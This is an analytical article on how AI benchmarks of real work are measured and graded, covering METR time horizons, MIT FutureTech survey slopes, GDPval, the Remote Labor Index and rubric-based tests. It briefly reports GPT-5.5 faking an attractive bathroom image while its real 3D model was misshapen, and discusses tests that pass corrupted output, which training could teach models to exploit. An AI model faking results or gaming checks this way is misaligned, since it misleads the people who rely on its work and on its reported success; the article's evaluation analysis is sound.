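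The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. That is roughly a tenth of METR's latest time horizon for the best public models, which is up to 27 hours. Missing context could explain much of the gap, since OpenAI's tasks come from a large existing research operation and METR's are self-contained.

But the two sets of hours may not be equivalent. Someone who knows OpenAI's code might finish a task in three hours that would take a METR contractor who is new to it a day or more. The models and the standards of success also differ. The comparison supports the critics' argument but doesn't show how large the effect is.

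OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates the models' improvement if the researchers have learned to pick tasks that agents are good at, but understates it if they now trust agents with harder work.

### The case against relying on these tests

Realistic tests are expensive, which is a fair argument for self-contained tasks. At the budget limits for July's Remote Labor Index runs, testing a model on all 240 projects could cost up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5. Three reviewers per project, at the launch average of 11.4 minutes each, add about 137 hours of human work. GDPval's launch grading took far more hours, but 11 minutes is a short time to inspect work that took a freelancer 29 hours.

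The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

AI can't yet replace the human reviewers. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that had matched human reviewers on older AI models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human reviewers gave it 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which agents do badly.

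Small, private tests are also hard to repeat. Epoch's 11 tasks got one attempt each, so one lucky or unlucky run could noticeably change a model's average. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun its tasks, and the mix presumably changes from month to month. With a self-contained test, a researcher can give the same task to this year's model and next year's, and know that only the model has changed.

The other weakness is narrow coverage. Epoch's tasks come from one research group and OpenAI's from one AI company, while the Remote Labor Index is weighted heavily towards visual and audio work. Only the Berkeley exam is broad, but its tasks are self-contained. The evidence on missing context therefore comes mainly from research and technical staff, and may not apply to payroll clerks or social workers.

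Scores on these tests started low but have risen quickly. From October 2025 to July 2026, the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold, partly because of the better set-up. The odds on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October. In the MIT FutureTech survey of self-contained tasks, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year. That survey covers an earlier period and started from much higher success rates, so the difference in pace may not last. But low scores on whole projects can quickly go out of date, so their date matters when they are cited as evidence that AI can't do such work.

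## Does task length predict difficulty in every job family?

A time horizon is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. If length made no difference, a model would succeed on the same share of ten-minute and ten-day tasks, and there would be no length at which its success rate fell to 50%. Length seems to affect difficulty a great deal in METR's results but hardly at all in MIT FutureTech's.

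METR and MIT FutureTech report slopes in different units, which hides how much the slopes differ, so the table below converts them. METR counts an answer as a success if it passes an automatic check, while MIT FutureTech counts it if an experienced worker finds it usable without edits. The last column gives a model's chance of success on a task ten times as long as one on which it has a 50% chance.

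| Data | Slope per doubling | Slope per tenfold increase | Chance on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 suite, average of models | 0.60 | 2.0 | 12% |
| METR, GPT-5 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 13% |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 20% |
| METR's 2025 data, MIT refit | 0.33 | 1.08 | 25% |
| MIT survey, Personal Care and Service | 0.12 | 0.39 | 40% |
| MIT survey, best models | 0.09 | 0.31 | 42% |
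| MIT survey, Computer and Mathematical | 0.09 | 0.29 | 43% |
| MIT survey, all models | 0.08 | 0.27 | 43% |

The slopes for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 follow from their 50% and 80% horizons:

slope per doubling = 1.386 ÷ log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

Here 1.386 is the log-odds of an 80% chance. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 analysis implies horizons of about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, respectively.

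In its July 2025 study of other domains, METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25 per doubling, because it considered the link between human time and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much. All 22 job families in the MIT survey fall below that minimum. The steepest slope is 0.12, and the steep end of the 95% confidence interval is below 0.2 in every family. The gap is wide, although the comparison is slightly unfair because METR fits each model separately and the MIT figures pool many models.

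The survey's computing tasks belong to the same job family as METR's software tasks, but their slope is about a seventh of METR's average. This gap is far larger than the differences among the survey's job families, so most of it must come from which tasks each group chose and how it tested them, not from a difference between software and other jobs.

### A 100-hour horizon with failures at one hour

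Mertens and colleagues fitted this line to all their ratings:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 0.54 and the chance of success is 63%. A ten-hour task has log-odds of 0.27 and a 57% chance. The chance falls to 50%, where the log-odds are zero, at about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. Taken together, these models therefore have a time horizon of about 100 hours, even though they fail on more than a third of one-hour tasks.

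A model with the same 100-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length would succeed on 98% of one-hour tasks. Most people who hear of a 100-hour horizon probably imagine a model like this one.

Horizons at other success rates are even stranger. On the survey's trend for the best models, a model released in August 2025 would have a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, far longer than any task in the data, and an 80% horizon of two or three minutes. Neither figure would help a manager decide what to delegate. METR similarly advises that a plain percentage score may be more informative for benchmarks where length and difficulty are only loosely related.

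### Similar doubling times, different progress

As the survey's 2.7-month doubling time showed, a flat curve can make slow progress look fast. Rearranging the formula for doubling time gives a fairer comparison, the yearly gain on tasks of a fixed length:

yearly gain in log-odds = slope per doubling ÷ doubling time in years

The gain was 0.41 for the best models in the MIT survey. For METR's original suite, METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 109 days, or about 0.3 years, among models released since 2024. Dividing the suite's average slope of 0.6 by this doubling time gives a yearly gain of about 2.

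Progress appears slightly faster in the survey when measured by doubling times, but about five times faster on METR's tasks when measured by the gains. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, a model released a year later would succeed on 69% of them at the survey's pace and 92% at METR's.

The gain of 2 a year is a rough calculation, whereas Mertens and colleagues estimated the survey's gain of 0.41 directly. The figure of 2 may also be too high for 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's newest suite, which again gives a gain of 2 if the slope is still 0.6. If the slope is closer to 0.41, as it was for Opus 4.6 on the previous suite, the gain is about 1.4 a year, still more than three times the survey's.

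In a "crashing wave" with a gain of 2 a year, the success rate on tasks of a given length would take about two years to rise from 10% to 90%. At the survey's pace, it would take nearly eleven years. Two years is fast for a profession, but workers would have some warning.

### Serial steps and constant hazard

The usual explanation for why longer tasks are harder is that they have more steps, and that one bad mistake can ruin the result. METR's July 2025 study cites Toby Ord, a philosopher, for pointing out that this implies an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. In the simplest version, the risk of a fatal mistake (the "hazard") is the same in every minute of human time:

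chance of success = 2^(−human time ÷ time horizon)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon has an 84% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 25% for a two-hour task and 6% for a four-hour task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses a public collection of mathematical programming problems, applies the same reasoning to chains of thought, where each extra block of reasoning multiplies the chance of success by another factor below one. The exponential curve needs one number per model, while METR's logistic curve needs two.

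If hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's published figures, it is less than a fifth for GPT-5 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. The slope would also be at least 0.69 per doubling, because doubling the length of a short task doubles the risk of failure, and on long tasks the odds of success fall even faster. METR's average slope is below 0.69. Constant hazard therefore overstates the effect of length even on software tasks, and it fits the survey's tasks badly.

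One possible fix is to let the hazard change with task length. In a Weibull model, the chance of success is e^(−C × human time^κ), where C and κ are constants and κ = 1 means constant hazard. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 correspond to a κ of about 0.5, so a task four times as long has twice the accumulated risk. On the MIT line, a task ten times as long has about a quarter more accumulated risk. METR found that a Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve.

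Differences between tasks of the same length could produce the same flattening, because averaging over easy and hard tasks gives a flatter curve even if each task has a constant hazard. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always fails on another third. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the about 60% expected if length and the model's ability alone determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent.

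Mertens and colleagues have a more general version of the serial-steps model. A task needs a number of steps that depend on one another, and this number grows with human time raised to the power γ. A model gets through a random number of steps before its first fatal mistake. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the result is exactly the curve that both groups fit, with:

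slope per tenfold increase = γ ÷ σ

If the number of dependent steps in software grows in proportion to human time, γ is 1 and a slope of 2.0 makes σ 0.5. With the same σ, the survey's slope of 0.27 makes γ about 0.14, so a task ten times as long has only 36% more dependent steps. Such a small increase is believable for something like a nine-month training programme, where a weak session in June doesn't spoil one the following February.

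The data show only the ratio of γ to σ, so a flat slope could also mean that σ is large, meaning that how far a model gets is very unpredictable. Mertens and colleagues attribute the differences between job families to γ, but nobody counted the steps. They say their results don't depend on this interpretation.

### Explanations for the gap

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. One was that METR's suite, unlike their survey, includes tasks that take people seconds and that models almost always pass. When they refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task length, so very short tasks explain little of the difference.

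Pooling is a more serious concern because combining results from strong and weak models can make the curve much flatter. For example, two hypothetical models might both have slopes of 0.6 per doubling of task length, but horizons of four minutes and 16 hours. Their average success rate would be 50% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks, which looks like a slope of only 0.2. Pooling may be why the MIT refit of METR's data gives a slope about half of METR's own average.

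Pooling the models doesn't explain why the survey's slope is so shallow. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model, and few were steeper than the pooled curve. Accounting for workers' demographics and which model wrote each answer gave a slope of 0.25 per tenfold increase in task length, and comparing tasks only within occupations lowered it to 0.17. The order of the answers had some effect. The slope was 0.36 in the early data, when every worker saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and 0.24 after the researchers randomised the order.

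#### Errors in reported time

Random errors in measuring the time tasks take people also flatten a curve, because some tasks that look long are really short and vice versa. To test this, the MIT researchers simulated a true slope of 1.08 and added errors to the workers' reported times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large.

The simulation probably makes this explanation look weaker than it is. It treats the reported times as correct before adding errors, but those times already contain the workers' own errors. Part of their wide spread is therefore error, so smaller errors would have the same effect. Given the spread of times in the survey, a median error factor of about 2.4 would be enough. That is plausible for one person's guess, since METR's noise model implies that its researchers' and experts' estimates were typically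 off by a factor of about two when it compared them with timed attempts.

If the survey's reported times contain errors as large as METR's, its true slope would be about 0.5 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.15 per doubling, which is nearly twice the published slope but still much flatter than METR's. Exact times would also steepen METR's curve. When METR tried to correct for noise, its horizons for Opus 4.6 implied a slope of about 0.53 per doubling, up from 0.41. Errors in reported time may therefore explain part of the gap, though surely not all of it.

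#### Determinate and open-ended work

Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may matter more than the length of the task. Looking for a subtle bug is a problem with a definite answer, and an early mistake can make all the later work useless, whereas a training plan can take many forms, and the rest of it is still usable if one paragraph is weak.

METR's results on video complicate this, because video questions have definite answers too. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a slope of roughly 0.14 per doubling of video length, close to the slopes of the survey's steepest job families. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant footage. Each doubling of that footage's length lowered success by about 0.9 percentage points, which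 was indistinguishable from zero.

METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more reasoning steps, since the questions stay about the same length. Video length is also a poor measure of how long the task takes a person, because people can skip ahead. At the other extreme, difficulty rises more steeply with length for LiveCodeBench's competitive programming problems than for METR's own tasks, and METR suspects that the hard problems are hard for reasons besides length. Length seems to predict difficulty when longer tasks also have more dependent steps or harder ideas, not merely when tasks have definite answers.

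METR's choice of tasks probably makes the curve steeper. If ten people could each write a section of a training plan, METR would count the plan as ten shorter tasks, whereas it is one long task in the survey. METR's rule favours work with many dependent steps, for which the serial-steps model predicts a steep curve.

#### The 700-word limit

Mertens and colleagues argue that if the survey's limit on answers hurt performance, it probably did so most on long tasks. That would make the curve steeper, so the limit can't explain why it is flat.

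But the limit could also have made long tasks easier. A specialist might need a week to produce a full leadership programme, but a model that has to fit it into 700 words can only write an outline. Writing the outline may take no more dependent steps than answering a two-hour request, just as a question about a long video may need no more reasoning than one about a short video. Workers would still report a week if they had the full job in mind. A survey with longer answers or finished files could test this. GDPval comes closer to such a test, and its win rates fell with task length, but OpenAI published no slope.

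*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses companies' internal data to compare the horizons implied by METR's trend with those for research inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. At 50%, the gap for OpenAI is only about tenfold. The gap would widen in this way if success fell more slowly with task length on internal work than on METR's tasks, and the two OpenAI ratios would fit a slope of roughly 0.35 per doubling. This is weak evidence because Naam's METR-based figures are extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. If this estimate is right, length matters less in OpenAI's research than on METR's tasks but much more than in the survey.

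### How well the data support METR's curve

Even in software, METR has few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% on tasks of two to four hours, which distorted its fitted curve. The post also argues that the logistic assumption nearly guarantees the trend, because a new model only has to solve one more task to extend it. That claim seems too strong, since the trend runs from seconds to hours and METR found that other reasonable curves mostly gave horizons within its published margins.

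The larger suite still had too few tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% when the public tasks are removed, mainly because of RE-Bench, where it did much better than Opus 4.5 on just four problems. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's headline score, the 50% horizon. The logistic curve treats a strong model's failure on a two-minute task as almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results to a perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The implied slope rose from about 0.4 to roughly 0.65 per doubling, so some of the apparent flattening among recent models may come from failures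 on easy tasks.

METR also corrected an error in its software, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat and raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. When METR compared alternative curves, giving all models the same slope produced the best predictions on unseen tasks. The differences between individual models' slopes, including the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 in the table above, may therefore be mostly noise.

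METR acknowledged in January 2026 that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on hard tasks near its 20% horizon, because METR's curve has only two parameters. It said a spline, a more flexible curve, would be better, but it had wanted a method people could easily understand.

#### The spline reanalysis

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis uses one spline for all the models. Their spline versions predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures. Because difficulty barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

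This mostly affects the history of the trend. The improvement in fit came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era, and the curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Length is still a good predictor of difficulty across METR's suite. But the relationship may not stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises with length, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models.

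Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its units are misleading.

#### Uncertain human times

METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. This modest increase accounts only for random error. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

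Such errors could go in either direction. METR's contractors may be slow because they don't know the projects, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that their pay encourages speed. They earn $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else who tried the task.

Differences in who attempted which tasks could bias METR's doubling time. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

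#### What the trend can show

A steady doubling time in the past is not enough to support a forecast. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results. They matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also distinguishes a model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its success rate on a random task of that length. The two can differ a lot. If a model always fails a third of two-hour tasks, it can't succeed on more than 67% of them, however reliable it is on those of average difficulty.

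Evidence from other fields doesn't fully settle these doubts. A critic replying in Transformer argues that METR's comparison across domains has many of the same weaknesses, because annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies train heavily for the benchmarks. Agreement between such benchmarks is still some evidence of a common trend, but weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

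Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Nobody can therefore say whether two doublings of a time horizon are equal improvements. Success rates have the same problem, since rises from 50% to 51% and from 98% to 99% both add one percentage point, but the second halves the number of failures.

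## What counts as success, and who decides

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. It earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam and produced acceptable work for 6.25% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Some of this spread comes from the difficulty of the tasks, since a long animation project is harder than a one-page stage plan. But the three tests also use different definitions of success, and changing only the definition can cut a model's score by half or more.

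Most studies use one of five standards:

| Standard | Who grades | What the grader sees | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes automatic tests (METR's time horizons) | A program | Only what the tests check | Accepts faults that no test covers; sometimes rejects correct work in an unexpected form |
| Usable without edits (MIT FutureTech survey) | A worker from the occupation | The request and a written answer | Misses errors that don't show in the text; strictness may vary by field |
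| At least as good as a professional's work (GDPval) | Experts in the occupation | The request, its files and two unlabelled results | Credits a model for beating a weak professional; experts often disagree |
| Acceptable to a client (Remote Labor Index) | Three reviewers | The brief, the agent's work and a freelancer's | Reviewers have to guess what the client would accept; nearly finished work counts as failure |
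| Meets every line of a rubric (GDP.xlsx, DAYJOB) | An AI judge with an expert's list | The list and the agent's work, plus the input file in GDP.xlsx | Fails work for one small omission; accepts faults that aren't on the list |

### The same code under two standards

The cleanest evidence comes from programming, because researchers can run tests on a piece of code and then ask people whether they would use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and passed those tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could add to its shared code without more work.

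One of the four passing attempts didn't complete the task correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers took. Neither percentage describes the agent's usefulness very well, because the 38% leaves out these repairs and the zero leaves out the work the agent had already done.

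The sample is also tiny. With no successes in 15 attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 20%. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict rules on documentation and formatting, but somebody writing a script for their own use can ignore such rules.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and addressed 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified.

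The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across all attempts, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, and the raw scores were 35 points below. (A sample of 47 puts a margin of about 13 points either way on the 68%, which METR's error bars leave out.)

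Maintainers in the study ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But each agent had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

The choice of standard can also hide progress. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, such as by ignoring the project's conventions. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose about ten points a year more slowly than the test score. That difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had set records, so the evidence that the gap is growing is weak.

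METR's time horizons depend on automatic scoring too. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no model would have more than a 50% chance of acceptance even on the shortest tasks, and the usual 50% time horizon would not exist. The real effect is probably smaller, because METR's self-contained tasks rarely have to fit into a large shared project. But a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a colleague would accept a model's work on half of all 27-hour tasks.

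### Tests that are too strict and reviewers who are too lenient

Automatic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way and would reject many others that worked.

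METR found far fewer tests that rejected valid solutions. Maintainers in its study reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found only one where this had happened. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a strong model kept failing. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the full set of 500, even if all the others are sound. That share hardly matters when models score 40%, but it could easily decide their ranking when they score above 80%.

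Human acceptance isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines code changes that coding agents meant to make software faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 14 altered the program's behavior in a way not mentioned in the description, and eight made the program slower at one of the three workload sizes tested. Some of the unmentioned alterations may be harmless. Still, the people who accepted these changes could read every line of code, whereas a survey participant sees only a finished answer.

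A merge also depends on more than the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) finds that some rejections come from a project's workflow rather than faults in the code, and that some successful changes include corrections by the reviewer. A raw merge rate counts those rejections as the agent's failures and those corrected changes as its successes.

### Every criterion or most of them

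In GDP.xlsx, the spreadsheet test by Garre and colleagues, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion set for the request. Each request has three to 30 criteria, about 11 on average. The median pass rate for the 20 models and settings tested was 19.3%, and the best agent's was 38.3%.

In one task, someone wants the codes in a clinical database for patients who haven't left home in over four weeks or who have arthritis. GPT-6 Astra gave three correct codes for housebound patients, but the file has eight. The model also didn't mention that one of the forms has no arthritis field. Its answer met four of the seven criteria, so it would score 57% with partial credit but zero under the strict rule. The strict rule seems right here, because a researcher who relied on those three codes could miss many patients without knowing it.

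Partial scores are also too high because many criteria either forbid an error, such as giving amounts in pounds when the request needs dollars, or apply only if the answer mentions a certain item. A blank answer satisfies nearly all of these. By the counts that Garre and colleagues give, it would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, or a third.

Garre and colleagues define a partial score but publish only full-pass rates. Their employer, Surge AI, gives both for GDP.pdf, a similar test that uses PDF documents:

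| Model | Meets every criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 64.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.5 looks more than 12 times as good as Mistral Large 3 in one column and one and a half times as good in the other. The top two models also swap places. A journalist could honestly report from this table that AI fails three-quarters of professional document tasks, or that it gets three-quarters of the work right. (The best full-pass rate has since risen to 33.4%, according to Artificial Analysis.)

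Strict scores also depend on how long the list is. If an agent's chance of meeting each criterion is the same, and its failures are independent:

chance of a full pass = (chance of meeting one criterion)^(number of criteria)

An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time would pass 57% of tasks with 11 criteria, but only 8% of tasks with 50, the typical number in DAYJOB. Real failures tend to cluster in the same answers, so actual pass rates should be higher. But splitting each criterion into several smaller ones can lower every model's score without making the work any harder, if the smaller criteria can fail separately.

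The choice of tasks lowers the scores further. Each GDP.xlsx author started from a piece of work at which AI had already failed. That's a sensible way to build a test that will stay useful for a while, but it means 38.3% is not an estimate of how much spreadsheet work AI can do.

### How often graders agree

GDPval's graders often disagree about whose work is better. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work:

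agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Agreement is 0 if one grader records a win and the other a loss, and 0.5 if one records a win and the other a tie. Average agreement was 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between an expert and OpenAI's automated grader.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. Two graders who guessed at random, each choosing the model 40% of the time, the professional 40% and a tie 20%, would have an agreement of 52%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell from a professional's. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because graders who nearly always vote against a weak model will mostly agree, even if they disagree about which of its few good results should win.

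Disagreement between graders makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a correct verdict, and each grader independently gets it wrong 18% of the time. Two graders would then agree about 71% of the time, as GDPval's graders do. A true gap of ten points between two models' win rates would be measured as about six and a half, and a model that was always better than the professional would win only 82% of comparisons. This calculation is too simple to correct GDPval's results, because GDPval counts ties as successes and some of its graders' disagreements are matters of taste.

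The small number of tasks also adds noise. With 220 public tasks, a win-or-tie rate near 85% has a margin of up to about five points either way, which is much larger than GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4. Each of GDPval's nine sectors has only about 24 public tasks, so a rate near 50% has a margin of up to 20 points, and most differences between sectors are uncertain.

Differences in strictness between fields are harder to deal with because they don't average out. One remedy, suggested by METR's human baseline, is to have the same graders assess people's work too. In the MIT survey, workers found 49.8% of legal answers and 63.9% of office support answers usable without edits. Nobody has collected human baselines for these ratings, but suppose workers had also rated answers by human colleagues, and lawyers had accepted 70% of these and office workers 90%. Dividing by those baselines would give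 71% for both job families, and the gap would disappear.

The automated grader is biased. It is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with human experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models often favour their own output. A small lead for an OpenAI model under this grader would therefore be poor evidence that the model is better. The grader also can't properly grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access. OpenAI recommends human graders.

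### Requirements that nobody checks

Even a careful grader who sees only the answer can miss an error. One GDP.xlsx request involves a workbook that tracks which products have the certifications they need. GPT-6 Astra recommended two products and said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab does identify them, and it shows that only one of the two products is ready. The answer is clear and includes what looks like an honest caveat, so a reader without the workbook would have little reason to doubt it. The GDP.xlsx judge can open the workbook and check the answer against a list of criteria.

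The rubrics also have gaps. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* examines a GDPval task in which the model must create a risk assessment form for organisations applying for federal grants. The public rubric awards up to 54 points, many of them for presentation and for citing the right regulations. It doesn't check whether the form works for every type of applicant, which the request requires. It also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the request exempts conflicts of interest, so a model could lose points for following its instructions. Human graders, who compare the finished forms as a whole, might notice both problems. The automated grader uses a rubric, so such gaps are more likely to affect its scores.

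Automatic tests can have worse gaps. The same paper audits 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor, and finds that in 13 of them, code could corrupt or omit some of the required data and still pass every test. In one task, a script has to upload a list of users. The researchers wrote one version that scrambled every email address, another that uploaded only the first user, and a third that uploaded five made-up users. All three passed all six tests. In another task, a script meant to archive support tickets could ignore the ticket system, upload an empty table, report that it had archived nothing, and pass all 14 tests.

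These examples show what the tests would allow, but not how often models exploit it. A model making an honest attempt would usually upload the right users, but reinforcement learning on tests like these could teach it that the contents of the file don't matter. Fixing the tests can take little work. In the user-upload task, one added check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file caught all three faulty scripts.

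A benchmark can leave a requirement unchecked without being at fault. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* calls an unchecked requirement an "evaluation gap" if the task or the benchmark's own claims include it, and a "scope boundary" if it comes only from the wider job. For example, a real grant office would also need somebody to approve the risk assessment form and file it properly. GDPval doesn't claim to test those steps, so its score can be valid for the form and still provide no evidence about the rest of the grant manager's work.

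## Which tasks are tested and how they are weighted

A job family's score also describes only the tasks that somebody chose to test.

In October 2026, Mercor published a map of how much of American work AI benchmarks cover. Its researchers picked 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to all the O\*NET tasks it seemed to involve. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%) and 208 of 923 occupations (23%).

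Even the covered occupations have only four or five covered tasks each, on average, when a typical O\*NET occupation has about 20 tasks. The differences between job families are large:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 21 of 51 | 41% |
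| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and Library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| Ten manual and service families combined | 15 of 382 | 4% |

The last row includes construction, food preparation and transport. Six of those ten families have no covered occupation at all.

Mercor combined the map with estimates of how workers divide their time, and found that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The 5% of tasks that benchmarks cover take up the other 10% or so, probably because benchmark designers favour occupations with large total wages. Benchmarks test lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could help with about as much. The imbalance is even greater for programming. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) cites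 an estimate that mathematics and coding get 39.7% of benchmarking effort, although the related occupations have only 3.5% of US jobs.

True coverage is probably higher than the map shows, as Mercor acknowledges, because any benchmark missing from its list lowers the total. Mercor also capped the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers coverage in software, and left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, which omits some of the work AI does best. It wanted tests in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question. The map evidently excludes the MIT FutureTech survey, which covers 6,648 tasks, so "no coverage" doesn't mean that nobody has tested AI on the work. The matching could also overstate coverage, because the language model could assign a prompt to any number of tasks. Mercor checked these matches against experts' judgements only for its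 own APEX benchmarks.

Mercor could earn money by supplying the experts and tests to fill these gaps. That is a reason to be cautious about the 90% figure, but hardly to doubt that benchmarks neglect most occupations.

### Manual jobs judged by their paperwork

In the MIT survey, Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which a text model could save time. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69.0%, but because of this selection the rate covers a mechanic's paperwork and not the repairs.

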